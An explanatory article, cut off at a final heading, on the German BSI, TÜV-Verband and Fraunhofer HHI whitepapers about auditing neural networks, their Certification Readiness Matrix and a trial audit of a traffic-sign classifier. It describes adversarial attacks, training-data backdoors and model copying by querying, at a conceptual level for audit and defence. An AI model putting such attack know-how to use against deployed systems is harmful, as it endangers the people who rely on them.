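# The BSI, TÜV-Verband and Fraunhofer HHI whitepaper on auditing AI systems

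## The 2021 whitepaper and why neural networks are hard to audit

In May 2021 and May 2022, three German organisations published whitepapers on how an examiner could check whether an AI system is safe and secure. The first, *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues, 2021), reviewed what auditors could and could not do with neural networks at the time. The second, which has the same title (TÜV-Verband, BSI and Fraunhofer HHI, 2022), added the Certification Readiness Matrix, a table for scoring which properties of a system auditors can already check.

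The publishers are a government office, a trade association and a research institute. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) is Germany's cyber security authority. It protects government networks, sets security standards for the IT that agencies buy and takes incident reports from operators of critical infrastructure. According to BSI's *Artificial Intelligence*, its work on AI includes basic research and developing requirements and test methods. The TÜV companies, which go back to nineteenth-century societies for inspecting steam boilers, are private firms that sell testing, inspection and certification. Most Germans know them from the regular roadworthiness test for cars. Their association is the TÜV-Verband, formerly VdTÜV, a name that appears in the 2021 paper. In *Akkreditierungs-Readiness als Voraussetzung für einen funktionierenden EU-Binnenmarkt* (2026), a position paper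 on accreditation, the TÜV-Verband describes its job as representing these firms' political interests. A duty to have AI audited would bring the firms business. The Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) in Berlin works on video compression, mobile and optical networks and, according to Fraunhofer HHI's *About Us*, methods that show how a neural network reaches its decisions.

An audit is a structured check of an AI system, and of evidence about it, against stated requirements. Certification is a statement by an independent body that a product or process meets stated requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary of the field, calls the statement a "declaration" if the maker issues it. Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a provider shows, alone or with an outside body, that a product meets legal requirements, though the standard applies the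 term to requirements of any origin. The EU AI Act later made such a procedure compulsory for some AI systems. According to a note in the standard, someone has to define the requirements before the audit begins. In 2021, defining them was a large part of the difficulty of auditing neural networks. Auditability is the extent to which requirements, methods and tools exist for checking a given system, and for neural networks all three were in short supply.

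### What an auditor finds in place of a program

The 2021 paper covers connectionist AI systems, its term for systems that run on trained neural networks. A developer can directly write a classical program or a symbolic AI system, such as a small decision tree, and a colleague can then read it. A neural network instead gets its behaviour from training.

Berghoff and colleagues divide a neural network's life cycle into five phases: planning, data, training, evaluation and operation. For a network that recognises traffic signs, developers first decide which signs it must recognise and under what conditions. In the data phase, they assemble labelled photographs. In training, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, often more than 100 million of them, until its outputs fit the labels. Developers then test the network on other photographs, and in operation it classifies what the car's camera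 records. Developers repeat these phases many times and rely on experience and intuition for much of the work. Many also start from an existing network or data set made by others, because training from scratch is expensive. Signs and roads change after the network is in operation, which is known as drift. The team then retrains the network, and someone has to decide how much of the evaluation to repeat.

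Classical software audits fall short for neural networks for three reasons. First, the input space is too large to test thoroughly. Even for a greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, the number of possible images has 2,467 digits, and a test set of any practical size covers almost none of them. Second, a network depends on its training data. It works well to the extent that future inputs resemble its training examples, so a gap or an error in the data becomes a fault in the product even if every line of code is correct. Third, people cannot read a network's inner workings. An auditor of aircraft control software can trace a requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it, but the corresponding part of a network is a mass of numbers that have no meaning individually.

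The paper grew out of a one-day workshop, "Auditing AI-Systems: From Basics to Applications", which the three organisations held in Berlin and online on 6 October 2020. Its 22 authors came from the BSI, HHI, several TÜV companies, Bosch, a British safety consultancy and universities in Italy, Germany and Switzerland. Fraunhofer HHI's announcement of 6 May 2021, *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (2021), presented the paper as a contribution to the EU's debate on a general AI regulation. The paper's scope is narrower than its title suggests, as it covers single neural-network modules and their security, safety and robustness (the ability to keep working acceptably when inputs or conditions change). Fairness comes up mainly in a warning that a system with better average results than humans may still do much worse for a subgroup, as with skin cancer detection for Black patients.

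### Attacks and defences

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a model give a wrong output. Researchers had fooled sign classifiers with stickers and face recognition with a printed glasses frame. The attacker looks for a small change that moves the input across the boundary between two classes. Full knowledge of the model makes this easier, but Berghoff and colleagues stress that secrecy does not protect a model, because attacks that work on one network often work on another and an attacker can also learn from a model's answers to queries. An auditor should therefore give little weight to a developer's assurance that the parameters are confidential.

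The whitepaper attributes neural networks' lack of robustness to the assumption in their training that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the training data. Except in very limited tasks, that assumption eventually fails. On this view, random noise and deliberate attacks expose the same weakness, and larger models with larger input spaces give an attacker more ways to turn a right answer into a wrong one with a small change to the input.

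Backdoor poisoning happens earlier in the life cycle, when an attacker tampers with the training data so that a chosen trigger later controls the model's output. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, so an accuracy test will not reveal the backdoor. Training has also worked as intended, because the network is meant to learn correlations and the attacker planted one in the data. Accidental correlations can do similar damage without an attacker, and researchers had found such cases in medical imaging. The defence that the whitepaper considers most promising compares the network's internal activity across examples of the same category and picks out those it processes differently. This worked only in some cases, so the whitepaper also recommends measures that are not specific to AI, such as security screening of developers and restricted access to the machines that hold the data.

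The preferred defence against adversarial attacks in 2021 was adversarial training, which adds manipulated examples to the training data. It is slow, protects only against the types of attack used in training, and offers no proof of robustness against others. Attackers who knew which defence was in use could bypass most of those researchers had proposed, and combining several defences did not always work better than using the strongest one alone. Certified defences, which come with a proof of robustness, existed for attacks confined to a patch of the image, but for other attacks they greatly reduced accuracy on normal inputs.

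One family of certified methods limits how far a model's output can move for a given change in its input. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (October 2026) describes these methods as still losing accuracy in exchange for guarantees that hold only for minimal changes.

### Formal verification

A test shows what a network does with one input, while verification tries to prove that the network behaves correctly for every input in a specified region. Logic solvers, which engineers use to verify ordinary programs, work poorly on large networks, and the 2021 paper presents abstract interpretation as the most promising approach. This technique encloses the infinitely many inputs in a region within one shape, passes that shape through the network layer by layer, and examines the shape that results.

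A small invented network illustrates the idea and its weakness. It has two inputs, x1 between 0.4 and 0.6 and x2 between 0.1 and 0.3. Its only hidden unit computes h = ReLU(x1 − x2), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The output is h − x1. We want to prove the output is negative for every permitted pair of inputs.

The simplest enclosing shape is an interval, a lower and an upper bound for each quantity:

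- x1 − x2 lies between 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.
- These values are all positive, so ReLU changes nothing and h also lies in [0.1, 0.5].
- h − x1 then lies between 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5 and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1.

The upper bound is above 0, so the proof fails even though the property is true. Since x1 is always larger than x2, h equals x1 − x2, so the output is −x2 and its true range is [−0.3, −0.1]. The computed range is too wide because the last step of interval arithmetic combines the largest h, which requires x1 = 0.6, with the smallest x1, which is 0.4. No input has both. The computed range always contains the true one, so a successful proof is sound, but a proof can fail even when the property holds.

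There are two ways to tighten the result. A verifier can record how h depends on the inputs as well as how large it can get, so that x1 cancels out and the range is exact. It can also divide the region into smaller pieces. If we split the range of x1 into four equal parts and repeat the interval calculation, each part gives [−0.35, −0.05], and the property holds in all of them. Both methods take more computing time. Splitting each of a hundred inputs into four parts would produce 4 to the power of 100 pieces. Tracking dependencies stops being exact when the value going into a ReLU can be either positive or negative, because the function has a kink at 0 and the verifier must enclose it in a looser shape. In a deep network, the resulting approximation error adds up from layer to layer.

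Berghoff and colleagues describe a trade-off between precision and computing effort in verifying neural networks. In 2021, techniques that gave complete guarantees worked only on small to medium networks, well below the size of those in practical use. Most of the work dealt with image classifiers and independent changes to each pixel, and techniques had only just begun to handle rotations. Berghoff and colleagues also saw promise in certifiable training, which builds the calculation of verification bounds into training and so produces networks that are easier to verify.

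Four years later, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, still called the verification of neural networks an open problem. The winner among that year's seven ranked tools combines fast bound calculations with systematic splitting. The contest continued with *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). Language models are even harder to verify. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* explains that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so a proof covering all of them is infeasible unless the permitted inputs have a special structure.

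### From single points to a whole system

Besides scale, another difficulty is that most proofs cover only a small region of inputs. Verifiers most often prove local, or pointwise, robustness. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives the usual definition: for a sample x0 whose correct class is c, the network must assign class c to every input within a distance ε of x0. Such a proof doesn't cover inputs farther away, where the property may not hold. For example, the toy network outputs 0.1 at x1 = 0.2 and x2 = −0.1, outside the region of its proof, and the property is false there.

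An auditor who has proved pointwise robustness for 10,000 photographs of traffic signs therefore knows about 10,000 small neighbourhoods. The next photograph, taken in fog or from a different angle, will differ from each of those photographs in most of its pixels and will probably lie in none of the neighbourhoods. Proving the property for another 10,000 photographs barely helps, because there are so many possible pictures. Berghoff and colleagues point out that establishing the robustness of the system would require proving the property for all future inputs, which is infeasible in most applications. They add that the robustness of a system had no clear formal definition, so a verifier had no statement to prove. They concluded in 2021 that nobody could fully audit an AI system by formal verification.

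### Explanation methods

If proof is unavailable, an auditor might at least want to see why a network decides as it does. Some methods examine the network as a whole, for instance by constructing the input that excites a given neuron most. For audits the local methods are more useful, since they take one decision and score how much each part of the input contributed to it. The 2021 paper sorts them into three groups:

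- Perturbation-based methods alter parts of the input and watch how the output changes. They are simple to apply, but most need many runs of the model, and the results depend heavily on the choice of alterations.
- Surrogate-based methods, such as LIME, question the model many times and fit a simpler, readable model to its answers. The explanation is then only as good as the fit.
- Structure-based methods, such as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), trace the decision back from the output through the layers to the input. They are much cheaper to run but need access to the inside of the network.

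The whitepaper rates the structure-based group above the others on a range of criteria. This ranking deserves some caution because Wojciech Samek of HHI, one of the paper's 22 authors, also co-authored LRP and the comparison cited to support the ranking. LRP has still had practical success, exposing an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag on the photographs. Researchers also found a classifier that identified pneumonia in X-rays by the word "portable" on the image. Both classifiers would have passed an ordinary accuracy test on similar data.

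The methods could not show how several regions of an image work together in a decision, and a map of important inputs is of little use when the inputs themselves mean nothing to a person. The field has since moved from identifying important regions towards identifying concepts. Fraunhofer HHI now also offers Concept Relevance Propagation, which, according to the institute, shows which human-understandable concepts a model relied on.

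### Claims, arguments and evidence

In 2021, no safety standard fitted AI well. IEC 61508, the basic standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, was not fully applicable. When no standard fits, safety engineers can use the CAE framework (claims, arguments, evidence), in which the developer states a claim about the system, presents evidence, and gives the argument that connects the two. For the sign classifier, the claim might be that it misses fewer than one stop sign in 100,000 on city streets in daylight. Test drives would be the evidence. In the argument, the developer would have to show that the test streets resemble those where the car will drive.

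Berghoff and colleagues also recommend defeasible reasoning, in which the assessors keep raising counterclaims, for example that the test drives included no signs with stickers on them or never took place when the sun was low. This guards against looking only for evidence in favour. CAE can also incorporate the techniques above, because a pointwise proof or an LRP analysis can support part of a claim without having to prove all of it. I think the main drawback of this flexibility for an auditor is that two competent assessors can disagree about whether an argument is good enough, and the framework has no threshold that would settle the matter.

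### Six trade-offs and two strategies

According to the whitepaper, the separate gaps share a common pattern. Whatever makes a network more useful or cheaper tends to make it harder to secure or audit. The whitepaper gives six examples.

1. A more complex model is harder to interpret and to defend.
2. A wider task needs more training and test data, which complicates verification and makes it less likely that the data represent what the system will meet.
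3. Stronger defences often reduce performance.
4. Keeping a system's properties constant under drift takes frequent retraining and testing, which costs money.
5. Auditors learn more with full access to the model and its life cycle, but such access conflicts with the developer's intellectual property.
6. External data sets and pre-trained models save money and open the door to new vulnerabilities, above all to backdoors that are hard to detect.

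The paper also lists ten promising approaches, several of which address these conflicts directly. Transfer learning makes retraining less demanding by adapting an existing network to a related task with far less data. A metric that combines performance on normal and manipulated inputs helps developers look for defences that sacrifice less accuracy. For broad tasks, synthetic data and simulation can reveal failures that road tests would take years to find. If a developer refuses access, auditors can sometimes build a substitute model and use it to prepare realistic attacks. For bought-in data and models, the paper suggests cryptographic methods and chains of trust, which can show that nobody has altered a file since its supplier signed it, but not that the file was clean when signed. The list also includes argument-based methods, the only entry the paper recommends specifically for cases where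 existing methodologies cannot be applied.

Berghoff and colleagues therefore recommend two strategies, both with high priority. The first is to create favourable conditions for auditing by defining the task narrowly, keeping the model as simple as the task allows, analysing the risks of the larger system around it, and giving auditors access throughout the life cycle. In an extreme case, the risk analysis may lead a developer not to use AI. The second is to invest in research, for example on better metrics, hybrid models that include human knowledge, and systems that combine a neural network with classical software as a check. Research might eventually make complex systems auditable too, but Berghoff and colleagues write that this had so far worked only to a limited extent, and they mark the possibility with two question marks in their diagram of the trade-offs.

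The first strategy could be used immediately, and it shapes the order of work the whitepaper proposes. Researchers and industry would start with a few selected applications where safety or security is critical, and find out which existing criteria and tools are useful there in practice. The results would go into a modular toolbox for other applications. Technical guidelines would follow, and then standards.

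## The 2022 whitepaper and its Certification Readiness Matrix

The three organisations held their second workshop in Berlin on 26 October 2021 and published a whitepaper on it in May 2022. Its 21 authors came from the BSI, Fraunhofer HHI, TÜV companies in Germany and Austria, Microsoft, Siemens, smaller technology firms, universities in Vienna and Berlin, and the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. According to the BSI, all the workshop speakers helped to write it.

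The Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act stated its requirements in very general terms. Requiring a system to be robust, for example, leaves open what an auditor should measure. TÜV-Verband, BSI and Fraunhofer HHI therefore called for audit schemes, methods and tools covering all the Act's requirements within two to three years, when they expected the Act to begin to apply. They also wanted a regular survey of what auditors could already check, so that research could be directed to the largest gaps. The Certification Readiness Matrix is their format for that survey. A footnote describes it as a "conceptual heuristic" that is not meant to serve as a certification scheme under German or EU cyber security law.

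### Rows, columns and scores

The rows of the matrix are the phases of the AI life cycle, followed by the system's embedding in its surroundings: the use case, the organisation that runs it and the physical world. A sign classifier, for example, works inside a car, and a carmaker has to maintain it. The seven columns are technical aspects that the authors consider objectively assessable:

- Security is resistance to attacks, above all those specific to AI, such as adversarial attacks, data poisoning and attempts to extract private data.
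- Safety is the protection of people, organisations and property against harm.
- Performance is how well the system does on the metrics relevant to its task.
- Robustness here refers to natural variation in the inputs, including situations that the training data did not cover.
- Interpretability and explainability are people's ability to understand how the system decides, either because the model is simple enough to read or with the help of an explanation method.
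- Traceability is a record of design decisions, data, models, training and operation, for example in technical documentation and logs.
- Risk management means identifying and ranking risks and using resources to make them less likely or less harmful.

Each cell gets a score from 0 (red), where no audit is possible, to 10 (green), where auditors can check everything. In the cell for security and training, the score would reflect how well an auditor can detect a planted backdoor. The scores rate the auditor's methods, not the product. A sign classifier could fail every test and still have a row of tens, provided the tests exist and give clear results.

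The authors wanted to compare such matrices between applications and over time. A year later, *Towards Secure AI Systems* (von Twickel, 2023) presented use case and time as the third and fourth dimensions of the assessment.

### How the authors combined the talks

For the published example, the authors first scored the individual applications that speakers had described at the workshop. They then took the highest score in each cell. Two invented systems show the effect of this rule:

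| Cell | Fingerprint reader | Parking assistant | Combined matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, evaluation phase | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Traceability, data phase | 3 | 8 | 8 |

Suppose an auditor requires a score of at least 6 in both cells to certify a product. Neither product qualifies, because the fingerprint reader's data are poorly documented and nobody knows how to test the parking assistant in bad weather. The combined matrix has at least 6 in both cells, but it describes a system that does not exist.

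The authors say that the combined scores reflect what is possible in principle. The scores would hold for a particular product only if the methods transferred from one application to another. For example, a robustness test for fingerprints on a clean glass sensor may not help with a system used in a car park at night. Separate matrices for each application would have shown such gaps, but the authors left them out "to avoid possible misunderstandings".

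Taking the maximum also favours overestimates. If four applications should all score 5 in some cell, and each estimate is equally likely to be one point too high or too low, the combined score is 6 in 15 cases out of 16, and 4 only if all four estimates are too low.

### The verdict and its weak points

The whitepaper found traceability, risk management and, in part, performance to be the most auditable. Auditors of ordinary software already check documents, logs and risk registers, and they can extend those checks to AI. Most of the remaining work was in security, safety, robustness and interpretability. The whitepaper described breakthroughs that would allow full auditability as "unlikely to happen in the near future".

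If auditors needed methods for every aspect within the whitepaper's timetable of two to three years, but four of the seven columns depended on unsolved research problems, the law was likely to apply before anyone could fully check compliance with it. The whitepaper set research priorities in response, which could narrow the gap but probably not close it in time.

The verdict is more reliable than the scores behind it because it agrees with the technical analysis in the 2021 paper, whose six trade-offs mostly concern the same difficult columns. The authors say they based the scores on experience and intuition. Without written rules, one expert might give a cell 4 and another 7, and a rise from 4 to 6 a year later could mean only that different people did the scoring. A rule could, for instance, reserve scores above 5 for methods that auditors have tried on a real product. The authors aimed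 to work out rules for all cells within a year and then update the matrix.

They also devised the layout only after the workshop, so nobody had asked the speakers to cover as many cells as possible. A second chart shows which cells each talk dealt with well, partly or not at all. A low score can mean either that no audit method exists or that no speaker happened to mention one, which also makes scores from different workshops hard to compare. According to Hochschulforum Digitalisierung's *AI Forum 2022* (2022), the third workshop, in November 2022, was to focus on explainable AI, particularly in medicine. Scores for explainability might well rise after such an event even if the field had made no progress.

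The matrix omits bias, data privacy and human oversight, although the draft Act had requirements on all three. The whitepaper classed them as ethical questions about users that others needed to cover. Even a completely green matrix would therefore leave an auditor without methods for part of the law. This division is also debatable, because attacks on private data already count under security, and an auditor can measure a model's error rate for one group of patients as objectively as for all patients.

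### Research talks

Unlike the 2021 paper, the 2022 paper has no numbered list of open issues. Outside the matrix, it describes challenges only in its summaries of the ten talks, which give the speakers' opinions and not necessarily those of all the authors.

Three talks came from research. One was about federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model by exchanging parameter updates without sharing their data. This protects privacy, but a malicious participant can sabotage the training. The speaker presented a method for identifying such participants by indirectly comparing the parties' data distributions.

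Another talk presented a network of only 19 neurons, modelled on a roundworm's nervous system, that keeps a car in its lane. Its developers could identify what each neuron contributed to a steering decision, but its inputs come from a conventional image-processing network that is still hard to interpret.

The third research talk covered attacks on automated cars. In one scenario, an attacker puts a sticker on a stop marking painted on the road, so the camera system no longer recognises it and the car drives on. The difficulty of such attacks depends partly on whether they have to work on a physical object. The speaker recommended that carmakers start from a set of typical attack scenarios, check models and data throughout the life cycle, and combine this with ordinary cyber security.

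### Robustness without an agreed measure

Carmakers already had two relevant safety standards. ISO 26262 covers failures, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse and functions that are inadequate even when nothing is broken. The speaker on camera-based perception reported that engineers still had no generally agreed method for assessing a neural network's robustness, and asked how much uncertainty a system should have to tolerate.

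The talk divided uncertainty into three groups by source: chance events such as hardware faults, the model itself, and parameters that shift with temperature, humidity or age. The speaker also put adversarial attacks in the first group, which is questionable. An attacker looks for the disturbance that does the most damage, so the odds of it occurring by chance are a poor measure of the danger.

To put a number on a disturbance, the speaker proposed the p-norm. If a disturbance changes the pixels of an image by d1, d2 and so on, its p-norm is (|d1|^p + |d2|^p + …)^(1/p). With p = 2 this is the ordinary length of a vector, and as p grows it approaches the largest single change. The choice of p matters. Take a greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels, and compare a small sticker that changes 16 pixels by 60 shades each with a dimming of the light that changes all 1,024 pixels by 10 shades:

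- With p = 2, the sticker measures √(16 × 60²) = 240 and the dimming √(1,024 × 10²) = 320.
- By the largest single change, the sticker measures 60 and the dimming 10.

The dimming is the larger disturbance by the first measure but by far the smaller by the second. A limit on "tolerable" disturbance is therefore meaningless until someone chooses a measure, and neither one measures whether a driver could still read the sign.

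The speaker's method generates test sets with increasing uncertainty and records how the network performs on each. This produces a curve, for example from 99% accuracy on clean images down to 80% on very noisy ones. Somebody still has to decide which curve is good enough for a car on a public road. The speaker warned that existing assessments often consider only the worst case, which might be too conservative. A worst-case test can fail a network that would rarely go wrong in traffic, but an auditor who tests typical conditions instead can pass one that any competent attacker could fool.

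### Validation data for automated vehicles

Engineers grade driving automation from level 0, with no automation, to level 5, where the car drives itself in all conditions. At level 3, liability shifts from the driver to the manufacturer, and validation effort then grows disproportionately up to level 5. A speaker on data quality said that validation requires enough data, accurate labels, and coverage of the objects that matter in a given traffic scene.

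The first two interact. Suppose a carmaker wants to show with 95% confidence that its classifier misses fewer than one stop sign in 100,000. The classifier must then detect about 300,000 independent, representative stop signs without a miss. If one label in a thousand is wrong, the test contains about 300 wrong labels, and each can produce a false alarm or conceal a real failure. Collecting more data of the same quality does not help, because the number of wrong labels grows at the same rate. The speaker pointed out that labels depend on the vehicle's own sensors and cameras, so some borderline cases will always be ambiguous.

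Relevance is harder to quantify. A pedestrian about to step off the kerb matters more than one behind a fence, but if a test counts both equally, a system can score well by detecting mostly the less relevant pedestrians. Someone has to decide which objects are relevant, and the less relevant ones are typically the hardest to label.

### What to document, and how finely

The talk on AI service providers covered the part of the matrix that looked easiest. Software companies have long had procedures for recording changes to code and controlling its release. For AI, they also need to track data and trained models, a practice known as MLOps. Microsoft's version uses audit trails, which follow a model from its data to its operation, and datasheets, which describe the data. A maturity scale grades how reliably an organisation does this. The speaker wanted the same standards to apply when the customer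 is another department of the same company.

MLOps directly covers only traceability and risk management. It can support other columns if a team adds acceptance criteria, such as a minimum score on a robustness test, but someone has to define the test first. The maturity scale mainly measures whether a team captures its results and how it tracks them, so a team could reach a high level with a bad model if it documented the model carefully.

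Traceability scored well because auditors knew how to inspect records, but the industry still lacked guidance on which results to keep and in what detail. A provider that retrains a sign classifier might store only the final accuracy, or also every training image, label change and intermediate version of the model. If it stores too little, an auditor cannot reconstruct a failure. The summary calls for rules that depend on the industry and on how severely a system could affect someone's life, and for a common vocabulary for describing data sets.

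### The TÜV AUSTRIA catalogue

The remaining industry talk presented an audit catalogue that TÜV AUSTRIA had developed with the machine learning institute of Johannes Kepler University Linz. According to *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the catalogue has about 200 requirements in three chapters, which cover secure software development, functional requirements for machine learning, and ethics and data protection. It applies only to supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples.

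Auditors first agree on the scope with the developer. They review documents, interview the people responsible and inspect test reports and other records. If the application passes, the certificate is valid for three years, with a monitoring audit every year. The developer may not change the certified model without a follow-up audit.

The auditors examine the data and algorithms that produced the trained network rather than trying to interpret the network itself. They often check that a process exists without verifying that it is correct. The developers must have a separate test set that they have not used during development. The auditors also check whether the performance measure makes sense. For example, if 100 of 10,000 patients have a disease, a model that classifies everyone as healthy is 99% accurate but misses every case.

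The catalogue assigns each application one of four criticality levels according to the worst harm it could do, and in 2022 it still covered only the low-risk levels, 1 and 2. Level 2 includes applications that could cause limited, temporary injury, while level 3 starts where someone could die. Only levels 3 and 4 require some insight into how inputs lead to outputs. The catalogue also assumes that the data in operation will keep resembling the training data, so it is poorly suited to automated driving. These limits left out much of what the matrix showed to be difficult.

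TÜV AUSTRIA applied the catalogue to an app that helps detect skin cancer. The audit raised critical issues with personal data and data bias, both of which the matrix excludes. The whitepaper gives no criticality level for the app, but a missed melanoma can kill, so level 3 seems to fit unless a doctor reliably catches the app's mistakes.

### Talks on standards

Under the draft AI Act, an auditor first had to know a system's risk class, because the class determined which requirements applied. The four classes were minimal, low, high and unacceptable. The draft defined unacceptable uses, such as social scoring, fairly clearly. For high-risk systems outside existing product regulation, it relied on a list of specific applications. The speaker on risk classes objected that the list was reactive, since lawmakers would have to extend it whenever a new danger appeared. The speaker also objected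 that a provider could escape the list by altering a product slightly, and wanted a systematic rule instead.

One candidate came from Tobias Krafft and Katharina Zweig, who classify a system by how much damage a bad decision can do and how far people depend on its decisions. A film recommender scores low on both. The scheme can handle applications lawmakers haven't thought of, but someone has to draw the boundaries between classes, and two assessors may disagree about how dependent people are. A list is easier to apply to the cases it names. The speaker's objection is strongest for new products, where a list offers no guidance.

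The International Telecommunication Union and the World Health Organization had set up a joint expert group in 2018 to explore standards for medical AI. Its members were developing benchmarks that test models on undisclosed data, so that developers cannot tune a model to the test before clinical evaluation begins.

The last talk concerned biometrics, where audit schemes were already well established. A central measure is the false acceptance rate, the share of attempts by the wrong person that a system accepts. This rate is measured with people presenting their ordinary faces, so it doesn't cover deliberate attacks. A face recognition system that accepts only one stranger in 100,000 may still accept an attacker wearing specially designed glasses nearly every time. Existing schemes also require countermeasures against spoofing, but the speaker warned that a system could pass those tests and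 remain open to attacks on the underlying model.

The speaker proposed adding three kinds of checks to the existing schemes. Auditors would test the model against adversarial attacks and examine its defences. They would check which features it uses, for example to make sure that a face recognition system does not rely on the background of the picture. They would also test whether an outsider can copy the model by querying it and use the copy to prepare attacks.

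## Trial audits and audit catalogues, 2022 to 2026

TÜV-Verband, BSI and Fraunhofer HHI had planned to write scoring rules for every cell of the matrix by May 2023 and then update the matrix. On 7 June 2023, Arndt von Twickel of the BSI presented the matrix at a conference of ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. The slides still cite the May 2022 version and include no scoring rules. No scoring rules, revised matrix or third joint whitepaper has turned up from the years since, so the 2022 example seems to be the only matrix the three organisations published.

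The third workshop, on explainable AI, was due in November 2022. Von Twickel's slides include an invitation to another on 10 November 2023, about the new challenges of generative AI, but no account of its results has turned up. Generative AI would have been hard to fit into the matrix, because the performance column requires a task with a suitable metric and people use chatbots for almost any task.

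By then the BSI was working on individual fields, including health care, finance, biometrics and mobility. It planned to use experience from each field to develop a modular catalogue of requirements and a toolbox, much as the 2021 whitepaper had proposed. Von Twickel presented mobility in detail as an example.

### Fifty requirements for AI in cars

In 2022 the BSI ran a project called AIMobilityAuditPrep with the car parts maker ZF and TÜViT, the IT security company of TÜV NORD. Bargstädt-Franke of the BSI said that testing standards for AI systems in cars "cannot be developed on paper" (eeNews Europe, *R&D project develops security guidelines for AI applications in cars*). The project's final report is dated 15 December 2022 (BSI, *AIMobilityAuditPrep*, 2022). *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, a 2023 conference paper by Alagarswamy, Berghoff and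 colleagues, describes the method and a trial audit.

The team went through the existing safety and security standards for cars, kept what applied to AI, and reworded or added requirements where a neural network differs from ordinary software. For instance, ISO 26262 recommends that engineers compare the design model of a function with the finished product. Nobody writes such a design for the inside of a neural network, so requirement 33 has developers explain the network's decisions instead. The 50 requirements cover performance, robustness, explainability, external monitoring and documentation, but the team left out fairness and privacy. Some requirements apply to the whole system and others only to its AI component.

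Each requirement has a grade for each of the four risk levels in ISO 26262, which run from ASIL A (lowest) to ASIL D (highest). A function's level depends on how often people are exposed to a hazard, how well they can control it and how badly it could injure them. An auditor who knows the level can pick out the requirements that the catalogue highly recommends for it. The three requirements in the trial have the top grade at all four levels, so the trial could not show whether the grading usefully separates low-risk functions from high-risk ones.

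To choose a system for the trial, the team compared ten uses of AI in cars. The ratings are relative to one another:

| Use | Safety relevance | Complexity | Attacks on the AI | Resources needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | high | complex | medium | high |
| Lane keeping | high | medium | simple | medium |
| Lane changing | high | complex | medium | high |
| Adaptive cruise control | high | medium | complex | high |
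| Route planning | none | simple | unrealistic | high |
| Traffic sign assistant | low | simple | simple | low |
| Driver monitoring | medium | medium | unrealistic | medium |
| Map-based localisation | high | medium | complex | high |
| Road user detection | high | complex | medium | medium |
| Behaviour prediction | high | complex | unrealistic | medium |

The team dropped route planning, driver monitoring and behaviour prediction because an attacker could hardly reach the AI in them. It then dropped collision avoidance, lane changing, cruise control and localisation because they typically need larger models and have fewer suitable data sets. From the remaining three, the team chose the traffic sign assistant because it was the easiest to test. Seven of the ten uses have high safety relevance, and only route planning has less than the sign assistant, so the trial covered a use where a mistake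 would matter comparatively little. Alagarswamy and colleagues planned to move on to more critical uses once the method had worked on an easy one.

### Three requirements and a sign classifier

The test system was a ResNet-18, a common image recognition network, that the team had trained on a public collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. In a car, another network would first find the sign and cut it out of the camera image. According to von Twickel's slides, the classifier identified more than 99% of ordinary test images correctly. For each requirement, the auditors chose and justified any parameters, described the procedure and gave a pass or fail verdict.

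Under requirement 7, the classifier's worst-case error must stay within an allowed limit. The team required an accuracy above 90% in heavy rain and used software to draw rain on 2,580 images. The classifier got 2,031 of them right, or 78.72%, and failed. In a second version, the team replaced the rain with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard adversarial attack that changes the pixels step by step to increase the network's error while keeping the total change within a set limit. The classifier got 552 images right, or 21.40%, and failed again.

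Both failures depend on the 90% threshold, which Alagarswamy and colleagues give only as an example. They say experts would have to justify the real one. At 75%, the same classifier would have passed in the rain. Sampling error is minor by comparison, at about 1.6 percentage points either way with 2,580 images. Whether the simulated rain resembles real rain matters more, and the team left that to experts too. An average over rainy images is also a rather mild reading of "worst case", because snow at dusk may be harder and the average counts a missed stop sign the same as a confusion between two speed limits.

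The rain result is weak evidence about the cars on sale, because the team trained the classifier only on the standard images. Developers often add altered copies to prepare a network for bad conditions, and without them a poor result in rain was to be expected. The trial still shows that testing against the requirement can reveal a weakness that an ordinary accuracy test would miss.

The attack result is harder to interpret. PGD changes the digital image after the camera has taken it, but an attacker trying to fool a passing car has to change the sign or its surroundings. Alagarswamy and colleagues consider tests against such physical attacks more important. They also give the attack limit as 0.3 without naming the norm or the scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the limit applies to each pixel, the attacker may shift every value by almost a third of its range, which anyone would notice.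 If 0.3 limits the length of the whole change as a vector, the altered image would look the same as the original.

Requirement 30 is that the training, test and evaluation data be independent of each other. The auditors checked this on paper, and the classifier passed because the source code split the data into three sets with no image in common. But such sets may still not be independent. If one frame from a video ends up in the training set and another in the test set, the network is tested on an image almost identical to one it was trained on. Alagarswamy and colleagues themselves warn against this and recommend using different recordings. In the slides, von Twickel says only that the data sets "appear independent".

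For requirement 33, the team specified that decisions should depend on the figure, colour or shape of the sign. They applied Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most influence the output, to 60 random images from each class. In all of them the highlighted area was around the centre, and the classifier passed. This is weak evidence, because the images are already cropped to the sign, so the centre nearly always shows part of it. The check makes it less likely that the network relies on the background, but it would probably not expose a backdoor that reacts to a yellow sticker on the sign, since the sticker would also be in the highlighted area. Alagarswamy and colleagues mention that auditors could automatically measure how much the background affects a decision, rather than judging it by eye.

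The classifier therefore failed the only one of the three requirements with a numerical threshold. The conference paper gives no verdicts on the other 47 requirements.

### The follow-up project and the BSI's guidelines

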